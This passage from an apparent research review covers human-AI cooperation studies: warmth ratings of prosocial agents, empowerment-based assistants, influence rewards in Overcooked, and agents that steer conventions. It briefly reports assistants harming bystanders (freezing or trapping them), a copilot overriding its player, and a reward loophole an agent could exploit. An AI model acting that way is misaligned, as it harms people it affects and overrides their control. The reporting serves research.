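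People rated the prosocial agents much warmer than the selfish ones (2.52 against 0.75, on what appears to be a 0-to-4 scale). They rated the steady agents more competent than the trembling ones (2.53 against 2.00). Both differences recurred in the later studies.

The second study repeated the procedure with 99 new people, but McKee and colleagues added 2 to every payoff so that nobody could lose points. People tend to react more strongly to losing something than to gaining the same amount, so some of the hostility towards selfish agents could have come from watching them take points away. The researchers changed the payoffs before changing how they measured preferences, to tell the two effects apart.

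They say that the raised payoffs preserve the dilemma, which is true when the partner would otherwise have collected the coin. Under both sets of payoffs, a player who takes the coin ends up 1 point better off than if the partner had collected it, and the partner ends up 3 points worse off. But if nobody else would have reached the coin, taking it lowers the combined score by 1 under the original payoffs and raises it by 3 under the new ones. A person therefore has a better excuse for taking a partner's coin under the new payoffs, especially if the partner is slow.

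The third study, with 301 people, replaced the question about preferences with a decision. Each person played one game with one of the four agents, rated it, and then chose whether to play another game with the same agent or alone. They then played that game for money. This choice is harder to dismiss as politeness than a questionnaire answer, and it resembles the decision to keep using a product or give it up. However, playing alone also removes a competitor for the coins, so someone could turn down a partner they liked to try to earn more.

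### Impressions and scores

In the first two studies, people preferred the prosocial agents to the selfish ones. Both kinds of agent played the same game and were trained by the same method, each with copies of itself, but the selfish agents received only the task reward. The comparison therefore comes close to isolating the effect of an intrinsic reward on human partners. However, each combination of settings had only one agent, and another training run might have produced somewhat different behaviour.

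McKee and colleagues then compared three ways of predicting people's preferences and choices. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each explains.

| Study | What it predicts | From which agents people met | From people's own scores | From warmth and competence ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, original payoffs | stated preference | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Second, raised payoffs | stated preference | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
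| Third, raised payoffs | choice to play again | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

The third study used a different version of R², so its figures can be compared with each other but not with those above. In every study, people's impressions predicted their preferences better than their scores did.

Warmth was the main influence on whether people chose to play with the agent again. In the third study, each extra point of warmth multiplied the odds of that choice by 2.1. For someone otherwise equally likely to choose either option, one extra point would raise the probability of playing with the agent from 50% to about 68%.

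The ratings also added information that the scores didn't contain. When the researchers put both into one model, an increase of one standard deviation in warmth multiplied the odds of choosing the agent by 2.27, compared with 1.47 for the same increase in score. Competence made no significant difference. The paper's main text describes competence as significant alongside score, but its appendix gives p = 0.44.

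The comparison may somewhat understate how much scores matter to people, because the screen showed the last three coins collected but no running total. People had to judge from memory how well they were doing, and they might have given points more weight if they could have seen them. They also rated each agent shortly before stating a preference or making a choice. Someone annoyed with a partner may have rated it less warm because they already disliked it. The experiment shows that changing θ changed both warmth ratings and preferences, but not that warmth caused the preferences.

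Mayer and colleagues found a similar gap in their target-chasing game, whose agents followed written rules. Ratings correctly predicted which of two agents people would choose 81% to 84% of the time, while measures such as scores and stolen targets did so 62% of the time. That game displayed the scores, so the missing total in Coins can't fully explain the gap. But one of the ratings was how far people agreed that "the bot and I were a team", which is close to a preference.

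### When competence counts against a partner

In the first two studies, people favoured agents they considered less competent, which McKee and colleagues had not expected. Of the two selfish agents, people preferred the trembling one.

This makes sense in Coins, where a selfish agent that moves efficiently takes more of a person's coins, so its skill is a threat. People also rated the selfish agents as slightly more competent than the prosocial ones (2.42 against 2.10 in the first study). Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026) similarly suggest in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* that people may have associated selfishness with competence.

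In their own experiment, they gave 400 people ten tokens each and asked how many to send to another player, who would receive three times that number and could return some. A short description introduced the other player as a human or an AI agent, as wanting what was best for the participant or for itself, and as good or bad at the game. People sent slightly more to players described as good at the game (5.56 tokens against 4.89), so the experiment didn't find that competence puts people off.

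The description of the player's intentions mattered more. People sent about 6.3 tokens to a well-meaning player, whether human or AI. They sent 4.85 to a self-interested human but only 3.47 to a self-interested AI. The well-meaning player was also called a "partner" and the self-interested one an "opponent", which may have increased the difference. The result supports the importance of perceived intentions, but it doesn't repeat the test in Coins, because people were reacting to a sentence about the AI rather than to its behavior.

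In a task with a fully shared goal, people also preferred robots that seemed more competent. In *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm*, Miyauchi, Groß and Chen (2026) showed 90 people simulated teams of ten robots that had to find a target area and gather there. Robots that spent longer telling others where the target was seemed warmer, and robots that kept further apart seemed more competent. In a model that put the measures on the same scale, perceived competence predicted people's team preferences slightly better than perceived warmth did (0.92 against 0.74), and both predicted them far better than the team's actual speed did (0.12).

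These people only watched the robots. In a second experiment, 16 people each controlled one of the robots, but Miyauchi and colleagues didn't ask them which team they preferred. The robots also followed fixed rules instead of learning by reinforcement. The contrast with Coins is still plausible, because a capable partner helps you when you share a goal, but in Coins it can take your coins.

### Concern without a convention

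The prosocial agents' rule of collecting only their own colour doesn't fit Lewis's definition of a convention, because a player who cares only about points does better by breaking the rule even if the partner keeps it. The rule also has no equally good alternative, since both players would lose points under the original payoffs if each collected only the other's colour.

The concern reward therefore solves a different problem from the one in the lever game. Two prosocial agents in that game would still have nine equally good levers to choose from, because both players always receive the same reward, and adding a partner's reward to one's own wouldn't change which levers are best. In Coins, the players can see what would be fair but need a reason to do it. A person doesn't have to learn a code or match a partner's timing to understand that the partner is leaving their coins alone.

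Coins shows that an intrinsic reward can change whether people want to play with an agent, even when the game requires almost no coordination. As with the Hanabi agents, people's opinions of a partner didn't depend only on the score. But an agent that earns high warmth ratings in Coins could still block a corridor in Overcooked, because Coins doesn't require it to coordinate its movements closely with a person's. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* likewise treats warmth and competence as related to the feeling of being a team but distinct from it.

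Partners can also take advantage of a considerate agent. Some people who played with the prosocial agents admitted taking their coins because it was easy, and a few felt guilty. One tried to hold back because the agent had been "too nice". The selfish agents made players angry, and one wanted to download the program and erase the character.

These comments don't show how common guilt was or whether it protected the agents. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025) combined results from many experiments and found that people generally behave less generously towards artificial partners than human ones. An agent that always left its partner's coins alone could do badly with people who felt no guilt. The preference ratings would not reveal this problem, because those people might like the agent very much.

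The games were also too short to show how people and agents would settle into a working relationship. In the third study, people decided whether to keep their partner after one minute of play. *Out of sync* (2026) describes a longer design, in which 17 student teams worked with an AI teammate in five weekly sessions. The teammate's role was either to challenge ideas or to include people in the discussion. The researchers thought people might come to accept a supportive teammate socially while still doubting its competence, and a one-minute game leaves little time for that difference to develop.

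## Empowerment: agents rewarded for keeping a person's options open

The prosocial agents in Coins learned to take their partner's score into account because training gave them a share of it. An agent's designer often doesn't know what a person will want, so there is no score to share. Some researchers instead reward agents for a person's empowerment, which measures how much control the person has over what happens next.

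### Counting options

Empowerment is the most information that a person's actions can carry about the states that follow. For a person in state s, it is

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

where A is the person's next action or series of actions, S′ is the state it leads to, and I is mutual information, the same quantity that underlies the influence reward. The influence reward measures an agent's effect on others, while this formula measures the person's effect on the world. The maximum covers every way the person might choose among their actions, p(a), so empowerment depends on what they could do rather than what they usually do.

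If each action always has the same result in a given state, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. Suppose someone on a grid can stay still or step in any of four directions. On open floor, the five moves lead to five different cells, so the person has log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of empowerment. At the end of a corridor, three of the steps run into walls and have the same result as staying still, so the person has only two possible outcomes, or 1 bit. The designer also chooses how many moves ahead to count. Over two moves, a person on open floor can reach 13 cells, which gives 3.70 bits.

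An agent can raise this number without knowing where the person wants to go. If boxes trap someone in a corner, moving a box helps with almost any goal. *AvE* (Assistance via Empowerment; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that controls four doors. One is too small for the person and two lead to the same place, so the robot needs to open only two doors to give the person every available destination. A robot that guesses the person's goal might open only the wrong door. Carrying the person to a destination wouldn't count as empowering them, because their own actions would no longer affect where they ended up.

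Du and colleagues compared goal inference with empowerment on a grid, using a simulated person with four heavy blocks around them. An agent that chose between two possible goals, one of them correct, freed the person and got them to the goal in every trial, taking 2.57 steps on average. When the correct goal was missing from its list, it succeeded in only 55% of trials. It sometimes pushed a block onto the real goal, and the simulated person then waited beside the block, which gave the agent no further clues. The empowerment agent, which doesn't guess a goal, succeeded in every trial but took 4.8 steps on average.

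### Sharing the controls of a lander

The same researchers tested empowerment with people in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to bring a spacecraft down between two flags. A trained copilot shared the controls and could replace the player's commands with its own. It couldn't see the flags and had only the player's last 20 commands as a clue to where they were. One version of the copilot learned from

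task reward + c × estimated empowerment

where the task reward favoured landing between the flags and c is a weight like β. Calculating empowerment exactly would have taken too long, so the program simulated ten random continuations from the lander's current position and measured how widely the final positions varied. This is a rough substitute, and because the player and copilot fly the same lander, it doesn't separate the player's control from the copilot's.

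Twenty people each played 50 rounds with this copilot and 50 with one trained without the bonus, in balanced order and without being told how the two differed. They landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the empowerment copilot and 17% with the other (p < 0.0001). Since only the bonus differed, this is good evidence that an intrinsic reward can help people. The study didn't test zero-shot coordination, because both copilots kept learning as each person played.

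People agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 out of 7, p = 0.007 after correcting for the number of questions). They also reported more control over the lander (4.7 against 3.6), but this difference was not significant after the correction. Their comments suggest this was because the copilot steadied and slowed the lander but took away some of their sideways control. A simple bonus for steady flight might have helped as much, but the study didn't include one.

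The bonus's weight, c, had to be small. When Du and colleagues set it too high, the copilot overrode the player and kept the lander hovering. A lander in the air can still go in many directions, whereas one on the ground has finished moving, so the bonus discouraged the landing the player was attempting.

### Using what the person actually does

Random continuations become a poor guide as a task gets more complicated, because few of them resemble what a person would do. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) replaces them with effective empowerment, the mutual information between the person's current action and a later state, given how the person and the agent actually behave.

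To estimate it, the program learns successor representations, lists of numbers that encode which states tend to follow from the current one. It makes one prediction that takes the person's action into account and another that ignores it. The agent's reward is approximately

ln[P(later state | current state, person's action) / P(later state | current state)]

Suppose a pot ends up full 60% of the time after a person adds an onion, but only 20% of the time on average. If the person adds an onion and the pot fills, the agent earns ln(0.6 / 0.2) ≈ 1.10. If the pot would have filled just as often whatever the person did, the agent earns nothing. The reward therefore favours help that gives the person's actions more influence over the outcome.

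The researchers also proved that, over a long enough horizon, high effective empowerment guarantees the person a minimum average level of success. The proof assumes that every state is reachable and equally likely to be the person's goal. Real goals are rarely spread so evenly. For example, a cook wants soup on the counter far more often than onions in a corner.

The researchers tested the method in the cooking game Overcooked. The agent's partner was a network that copied human play, and no people took part. The table gives average scores.

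| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the partner's reward | AvE | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment came first in every kitchen, but in Cramped Room the human proxy scored 69 even with a partner that moved at random (last column), so the proxy must have done much of the cooking itself. The comparison also includes no agent trained on the task reward, so it can't show whether a kitchen helper should learn from empowerment when the designer already knows that the goal is soup.

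The agent's behaviour in Coordination Ring is more informative than its score there. It learned to wait until its partner put an onion in an empty pot and then add one to the same pot, even though another pot was nearly full. A person might like an agent that follows their lead, but might also wonder why it ignored the nearly full pot.

### Rewarding agents for staying responsive

Agents that train together can learn to act on what their partners usually do and stop paying attention to what they are doing now. In *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions with the Social Intrinsic Motivation of Transfer Empowerment*, van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2022) add a reward meant to prevent this. Transfer empowerment is the most information that one agent's action could carry about another agent's next action:

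E(k → j) = max over ω of I(Aₖ at time t; Aⱼ at time t + 1)

where ω is a hypothetical way for agent k to choose its actions. Agent k doesn't have to behave like that. The program only asks how far agent j would respond if it did.

Transfer empowerment avoids a drawback of the influence reward, which shrinks as an agent's behaviour becomes more regular. In the earlier example of an agent that steps forward or stays still, transfer empowerment is 0.37 nats however often the agent steps forward, because the partner would still respond if the agent did something else. Agents can therefore settle into a good routine without losing the reward.

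Van der Heiden and colleagues tested it with pairs of simulated agents. A speaker knew which landmark was the target and sent symbols to a listener, which had to reach the target. The table shows the listener's average distance from the target, so lower is better.

| Task | No extra reward | Influence reward | Transfer empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three coloured landmarks, three symbols | 0.221 | 0.716 | 0.414 |
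| Six unmarked landmarks, five symbols | 0.440 | 0.949 | 0.460 |
| The same with obstacles, landmarks hidden from the listener | 0.520 | 1.076 | 0.440 |

The reward hurt performance in the easy task, where one symbol per landmark is enough, and helped in the hardest, where the speaker has to steer. It also cut the rate of hitting obstacles in the hardest task from 0.603 to 0.266. The influence agents used a different underlying learning method, so their poor scores may not be due to the reward.

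No people took part, and the agents didn't work with unfamiliar partners, which van der Heiden and colleagues say was not their aim. In the hardest task, the trained listener stopped for one symbol and moved in a consistent direction for each of the others, so a person who took over as speaker could probably learn the code by sending each symbol and watching what the listener did. Taking over as listener would be harder, because the reward does nothing to make the speaker's symbols meaningful to a newcomer.

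### A coding assistant that stops early

More recently, Ellis, Myers and colleagues used empowerment to train a language model that suggests code as a programmer types (*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, 2025). Coding assistants often start a long block of code well, then make a decision the programmer disagrees with. The new assistant completes the obvious part and leaves the decision to the programmer.

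The method relies on predictability. When someone types routine code, each keystroke says little about where the program is going, so they lose little control if the assistant types it for them. The training program takes a piece of existing code and finds the longest continuation that satisfies

−log₂(probability of the continuation) < η

with a language model supplying the probability. With η at 4, the continuation must have a probability above 1/16. If the next few words have a combined probability of 0.3 and a further choice would reduce it to 0.02, the example ends before that choice. The assistant then learns to produce suggestions of this length. It learns from stored text instead of by reinforcement learning, and in this case another language model had written the code.

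Unpredictability is only an upper limit on empowerment, so the method will sometimes stop in the wrong place. A variable's name may be hard to guess but make no difference to what the program does, and a predictable line may contain a decision the programmer wants to reconsider.

Eighteen programmers tried the assistant in a double-blind study. Each worked on a Python problem alone for 25 minutes, then with this assistant and a comparison assistant for 15 minutes each, in random order. The comparison assistant was the same language model without the training, limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion.

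| Measure | Empowerment assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Would enjoy using more | 78% of people | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference was significant (p = 0.015), and so were the differences in acceptance and deletions. But people accepted fewer suggestions in total from the empowerment assistant, about 17 each compared with 21 from the other assistant. They may also have deleted less because its suggestions were about half as long. The other assistant had no training on programming problems, so the study can't separate the effect of the stopping rule from the effect of extra training on code.

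Ellis and colleagues compared the empowerment assistant with assistants trained on suggestions of fixed or random length, using a language model as the programmer. The empowerment assistant led to more correct programs than any of the others. This supports the stopping rule, but only with a simulated programmer.

People's approval of an assistant may be a poor measure of whether it leaves them in control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that users gave higher ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them. The study didn't test assistants trained for empowerment, but its results suggest that people sometimes like handing over a decision, at least in the short term.

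### When fewer options work better

Hovering above a landing site instead of landing keeps options open but defeats the purpose. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives another example. Having a child limits a family's choice of holidays, but people would not want an assistant to discourage them from having children for that reason.

Effective empowerment reduces this problem by considering what people actually do. However, it is zero for someone who sensibly does the same thing every time, even if they are free to do something else, because actions that never vary can't carry information. Du and colleagues propose combining empowerment with goal inference, so that an agent could keep options open while it is unsure of the person's goal and help more directly once it knows. They had not yet built such an agent.

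Conventions raise a further difficulty because many of them work by removing options. Drivers give up the left side of the road so that everyone can travel safely. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* describes a similar case in a simulated flock of 125 agents. Under the usual rule, each agent turns to match its neighbours. As the flock comes to move in one direction, which happens soon, each agent has less control over its own heading. When the agents instead act to maximise that control, they never agree on a direction and form two streams moving in opposite directions.

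These agents pursued their own empowerment, not a person's, and the result depends on treating headings as the outcomes that matter. The same paper notes that agents in earlier work, which tried to keep many future views open, did align. For drivers, the number of places they can reach in an hour would be a better measure of empowerment than the number of ways they can turn the wheel in the next second. A designer who wants empowerment to favour a useful convention therefore has to choose the right outcomes and a long enough time horizon.

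Even then, the reward may not lead the agent to a convention that people share. Suppose the only outcome that counts in the lever game is whether the pair scores. If the agent pulls a lever at random, the person's choice doesn't affect the pair's chance of scoring, so the person's empowerment is zero. If the agent always pulls the same lever, the person can choose whether to match it, which gives them 1 bit of empowerment. But they get the same 1 bit whichever lever the agent uses, including the odd one. Empowerment therefore rewards the agent for being consistent, but the person still has to find out which lever it has chosen.

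### Whose options to protect

An assistant that clears one person's path may push a box into someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed an assistant and two simulated people, a user and a bystander, on a small grid with boxes and walls. They trained the assistant to help the user and checked whether the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

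The experiments used 100 random layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. When the assistant maximised the user's empowerment, the bystander lost out in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. When it inferred the user's goal, the bystander lost out in 49% to 96%. Any loss counted, however small, so the percentages don't show how large the losses were.

The assistants harmed bystanders in several ways. One stayed on the bystander's goal. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them didn't help the user. The 96% figure came from an assistant that could freeze the bystander for three steps and did so whenever the bystander moved near the user. An empowerment assistant with the same ability restricted bystanders in only 27% of layouts. Yang and colleagues suggest that it had less reason to freeze the bystander because its calculations already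 assumed the bystander would move at random.

One possible remedy is to reward the assistant for both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had restricted the bystander, this increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached significantly fewer goals as a result. Weighting the two people equally also needs justification, and with many bystanders the assistant would need to know what each of them could do.

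In a version of the flock with 100 agents, all the weight went to a single leader, and the other 99 acted to increase its empowerment. They gave up their own freedom to increase the leader's, lining up with one another while it moved the opposite way.

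## Influence rewards with human teammates in Overcooked

Influence rewards favour an agent's effect on its partners, unlike empowerment rewards, which favour a person's control over events. Jaques and colleagues tested their influence reward only with artificial agents. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) used a different influence reward to train an agent in Overcooked, then had 30 people play with it. Their method, Influence-Based Team Steering, trains a set of practice teams, a program that recognises how a team is working, and finally the agent that plays with people.

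### Rewarding a teammate's follow-up

The method is meant for kitchens where a team must complete several steps in order before it scores. In the three-player version of a kitchen called Pipeline, cooks do best by passing onions along a line. Agents trained on the team's reward alone rarely discover this, because putting down an onion earns nothing until someone else carries it to a pot. Two standard learning methods scored 68% and 63% less there than a simple hand-written passing routine.

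Sheng and Paleja therefore gave five practice teams an extra reward for actions that make a teammate's follow-up more likely. At each step, the program picks the action that it expects to change the kitchen most, judging by where the cooks and objects are and who is holding what. It then checks whether a teammate takes that action within the next four steps. One network predicts this from the situation alone, and another also takes into account what the agent has just done. The agent earns

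influence reward = average over teammates of max(q − ω, 0)

where q is the predicted probability of a follow-up given the agent's action, and ω is the probability without that information.

Suppose a teammate's chance of following up rises from 0.3 to 0.5 when the agent puts an onion on the counter. The agent receives a reward of 0.2, or 0.1 if there is a second teammate whose chances stay the same. Jaques and colleagues reward an agent for any change in a partner's behaviour, but this reward applies only when a follow-up becomes more likely, so an agent that prevents a follow-up by blocking a corridor receives nothing.

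The reward doesn't depend on whether the follow-up is useful. Each action in the game is one of six basic commands, such as stepping north or using whatever is in front of the cook, so the program can't identify a teammate's purpose from the command. Sheng and Paleja acknowledge that influence doesn't necessarily help with the task.

The four-step window is a compromise. In tests with three machine players, lengthening it from one step to four raised the average score by 31.7% in Pipeline and 9.1% in Asymmetric Advantages, presumably because teammates need time to walk over and respond. Lengthening it to seven steps lowered the scores by 32.1% and 6.7%. Over a longer period, a teammate is more likely to take the action anyway, so the follow-up is weaker evidence of the agent's influence.

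The practice teams' full reward is

task reward + 5 × influence reward + 0.01 × diversity bonus

where the diversity bonus is the one for rare actions from maximum-entropy population training. The influence reward is usually only about 0.001 per step, so even with a weight of 5 it stays small once a team regularly makes soup.

### Why a bonus for handovers failed

Rewarding handovers directly would be simpler. Sheng and Paleja tried this by adding a bonus whenever one agent put an item down and another soon picked it up. The table gives average scores over 12 training runs for three-player machine teams.

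| Training | Pipeline | Asymmetric Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 105.1 | 176.7 |
| With a bonus for handovers | 48.0 | 107.7 |
| With the influence reward | 155.5 | 195.6 |

Agents receive the bonus immediately, while a soup takes many steps and depends on every teammate's work. In some runs, agents apparently got stuck passing the same items back and forth, which earned the bonus without producing any soup. In others, they largely ignored the bonus. Scores therefore varied widely, with a standard deviation of 47.7 in Pipeline, almost as large as the average. The handover measure described earlier avoids this problem by counting only onions that end up in a finished soup.

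The influence reward did better because it can also favour other kinds of help, such as making room for a teammate to reach a pot. When Sheng and Paleja added it to the same learning method in 14 kitchens for two to four players, the average score rose in all of them, though some gains were tiny. With a second learning method, the average rose in 12 of the 14. The agents in these tests played with the partners they had trained with, so the results show that the reward helps machine teams learn to cook, but not whether it helps agents work with partners they haven't trained with.

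### From practice teams to a steering agent

Once the five teams are trained, a second program learns to tell them apart. It looks at the last 20 steps of play, including each cook's position, direction, held object and action, and estimates the probability p(m) that this is how team m plays. Each team also has a quality score S(m) between 0 and 1, based on how many points it earns. Together these give an estimate of how promising the current way of working is:

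Q = Σ p(m) × S(m)

The agent then trains with frozen members of the practice teams and earns

task reward + 0.5 × max(Q ten steps later − Q now, 0)

Suppose there are only two practice teams, with quality scores of 1 and 0.4. If the current play looks 25% like the better team and 75% like the other, Q is 0.55. If the proportions have reversed ten steps later, Q is 0.85, and the agent earns a steering reward of 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15. The agent isn't penalized when Q falls, so it could in principle collect the reward repeatedly by letting Q fall and raising it again. Sheng and Paleja chose a low weight to keep the task more important than the steering reward.

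They train one such agent for each position in the kitchen, then train a final network to imitate all of these agents so that it can play in any position. This network also receives the second program's summary of recent play, which lets it respond to how its current teammates are working.

The influence reward shaped the final agent's practice partners, much as the diversity bonus does in maximum-entropy training. The final agent never received this reward itself, and the agents it imitates received the task and steering rewards. Any benefit to people from the influence reward must therefore have come indirectly, through the ways of working that the practice teams discovered.

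Before testing the steering agent with people, the researchers paired it with GPT-5-mini, a language model instructed to act as an agreeable, extraverted or neurotic cook. Teams averaged 186.9 points with the steering agent, 158.6 with GAMMA, 133.7 with an agent trained with a maximum-entropy population and 110.6 with Fictitious Co-Play. These partners at least came from outside the training population, but a language model told to act anxious may hesitate at different moments and for different reasons than an anxious person would.

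### Ten people alone and ten pairs

The human study had 30 participants. Ten each played in a team of two with an agent, and the other twenty formed pairs that played in teams of three with an agent. Every team played Forced Coordination, Pipeline and Asymmetric Advantages, in that order, with each of three agents in random order. The agents were the steering agent, GAMMA and the one trained with a maximum-entropy population. People could practise for as long as they liked beforehand but weren't allowed to talk during the games.

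The steering agent's teams scored significantly higher than the others in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size. The table shows average scores, with p-values for the difference from the steering agent.

| Team and kitchen | Steering agent | Maximum-entropy population | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person and an agent, Pipeline | 251.4 | 217.0 (p = 0.039) | 173.7 (p = 0.0039) |
| Two people and an agent, Forced Coordination | 479.1 | 435.1 (p = 0.035) | 423.0 (p = 0.035) |

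The scoring gives 3 points for each onion put in a pot, 5 for collecting the cooked soup and 20 for serving it. If the human scores include all of these, a complete soup is worth 34 points. The smallest of the four leads would then equal about one extra soup per game, and the largest a little over two.

Sheng and Paleja planned twelve comparisons, two for each kitchen at each team size, and these four were the only significant ones. Chance alone would produce, on average, fewer than one significant result in twelve, so the agent probably has some advantage. But they corrected the p-values only for the two comparisons within each kitchen. Correcting for all twelve by the same method would leave only one significant, the lead over GAMMA in two-player Pipeline, at about p = 0.02. The other eight results don't show that the agents were equally good, because with ten teams only large and consistent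 differences are likely to reach significance.

The researchers' explanation also fits these results only partly. They argue that the method helps most when a team must complete many actions in sequence before scoring, which is consistent with the result in two-player Pipeline. But when agents played only with each other, the influence reward raised scores most in three-player Pipeline, where teams that included humans showed no significant difference.

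After finishing all three kitchens with an agent, people rated how much they trusted it, how smoothly the team worked, how fairly it shared the work and how satisfied they were. The steering agent generally compared well with the other two agents, but in the three-player teams people trusted all the machine teammates less than their human one. As in Hanabi and Coins, a higher score was evidently not enough to win people over. The questionnaire asked about "human teammates" and "AI teammates" separately, and nearly everyone took part in person, so politeness towards someone in the room may explain some of the gap in trust.

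### What the study leaves open

The human study didn't include a version of the agent whose practice teams had trained without the influence reward. The competing agents lacked that reward, the steering reward and the program that recognises how a team is working, so any of these, or a combination of them, could have produced the higher scores. The tests that isolated the influence reward involved only machines, so they can't show which part helped people.

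It is also unclear whether the agent influenced its human teammates. Sheng and Paleja measured scores and opinions, but a team can score more because the agent fits in better with what people are already doing. The agent trained with frozen partners, which could react to an onion on the counter but could not learn a new habit from the agent. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes between prompting a partner and changing the partner's strategy. An agent might pass a plate to a partner who is good at serving, to get them to serve the soup. Lasting influence would mean changing the partner's strategy so that they went on serving without a prompt. The influence reward in the practice teams covers only four steps ahead, which suits a prompt better than a change of strategy.

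The game also waited for every player before each step, so the agent couldn't gain an advantage through speed, and a person who stopped to think lost no playing time. A game of 400 steps took three to six minutes, or roughly one to two steps a second. Games in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* ran at ten steps a second, so hesitation used up playing time. The waiting helped all three of Sheng and Paleja's agents, so it doesn't explain why one did better, but the scores may not carry over to a game that doesn't wait for players.

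Sheng and Paleja also left that earlier study's agent out of their comparison, although they describe it as outperforming both GAMMA and the maximum-entropy agent. They excluded it because it chooses among ready-made, higher-level actions, which would have given it extra knowledge of the task.

### Learning to lead from partners that can follow

An agent can also learn to steer its teammates without a reward for influence. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) point out in *ConventionPlay* that methods such as Fictitious Co-Play teach an agent to follow even a poor convention, because none of its practice partners switches to a better one.

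Their method adds partners that can switch conventions. It first trains many agents in self-play and groups them into conventions by which of them score well together. It then trains a second set of agents, each of which practises with two or more conventions but never all of them. The final agent trains with both sets and earns only the task reward. It can't tell at first whether a partner knows a better convention, so it learns to try one and see whether the partner follows. In an earlier version of the work, Sriraman and colleagues compare this to two strangers trying out languages until they find the best one they share.

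The researchers tested the agent in three games where some conventions earn higher scores than others. In the first, two players try to choose the same action out of eight over 20 rounds. In the second, they have to meet at one of six landmarks. In the third, Task-Relay, they build an object together using one of five methods. The table shows the average share of the best possible score that the agent achieved with each kind of partner when every convention had a different value. ConventionPlay has two versions, and these figures are for the one that did better overall.

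| Game | Fixed partners: Fictitious Co-Play | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Adaptive partners: Fictitious Co-Play | Adaptive partners: ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | 95% | 86% | 39% | 81% |
| Meeting at a landmark | 87% | 97% | 75% | 91% |
| Task-Relay | 53% | 63% | 18% | 67% |

Sriraman and colleagues report an overall gain of 10 to 50% with adaptive partners and a loss of 0 to 5% with fixed ones. The loss in the matching game looks larger in the table because the table compares each score with the best score possible with that partner. When the partner was fixed on the least valuable action, the agent kept trying other actions for three to six rounds, while most of the other agents matched the partner after one to three.

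All the partners were artificial, and the adaptive ones in these tests came from the same kind of procedure as those in training. The agent also did better than its rivals with most of the hand-written adaptive partners, but those were simple. In the matching game, for example, they repeated one action until they saw another that they knew, then copied it for the rest of the game. A person might switch back, mistake the agent's attempt to influence them for an error, or try to influence the agent at the same time.

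*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea with people. In its kitchen, two cooks must agree on one of three salads without talking, and each salad needs an ingredient from both of them. The researchers first trained partners with fixed, hand-designed cooks, so the partners learned to wait and see which salad the other cook was making. They then trained the final agent with these partners, and it learned to choose first. With new partners of this kind, the agent committed to a salad first in 79.6% of games, and the partner followed in 84% of those.

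Twenty-five people played two rounds of five games with this agent and two with PACE, an agent trained to identify and adapt to fixed partners. They delivered a salad in 79.6% of games with the new agent and 52.0% with PACE (p = 0.024). The success rate rose over the five games of a round with the new agent but stayed flat with PACE. People also felt less time pressure with the new agent and rated it more adaptive, but their ratings of how proactive the two agents seemed didn't differ significantly.

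The two agents differ in both design and training partners. But Biswas and colleagues also trained the same design both ways and tested it with machines. Its success rate with adaptive partners was 63% after training with fixed partners and 82% after training with adaptive ones. The training partners are therefore a plausible reason for the result with people. It is less clear that people did better because the agent led them, since they noticed its flexibility more than its initiative.

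### When an agent should steer

If two cooks each wait to see what the other will make, they get nothing done. Sriraman and colleagues saw the same deadlock in Task-Relay, where agents trained only to follow kept putting off a choice. Someone has to commit first, even when all the options are equally good. But breaking a deadlock is different from trying to move a person away from a convention they have already chosen.

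A simple calculation shows when the second kind of steering is worth trying. Suppose a team will play n rounds and its current convention earns 1 per round. A better one earns v, and the person will switch to it with probability p. The agent tries to lead for k rounds, during which the team earns nothing, and gives up if the person hasn't switched. Steering then earns more than following on average if

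p > k / [(n − k)(v − 1)]

If the better convention earns 1.5 and the attempt takes 4 rounds, steering increases the expected reward in a 20-round game only if the person has more than a 50% chance of switching. In a 200-round game, a chance of just over 4% is enough. If the two conventions are equally good, like driving on the left or the right, steering never increases the expected reward.

This leaves out how people feel about being led. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) built those feelings into a robot's planning. A person used a joystick to guide a robot arm towards one of two bottles, and the robot knew which was the better choice. It estimated how adaptable the person was, meaning how likely they were to switch to the robot's goal, and it lost reward while it seemed to be heading for a bottle the person didn't want. The robot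 kept going if the person was adaptable, because the disagreement would soon end, but gave way if they were stubborn, because the penalty would have built up.

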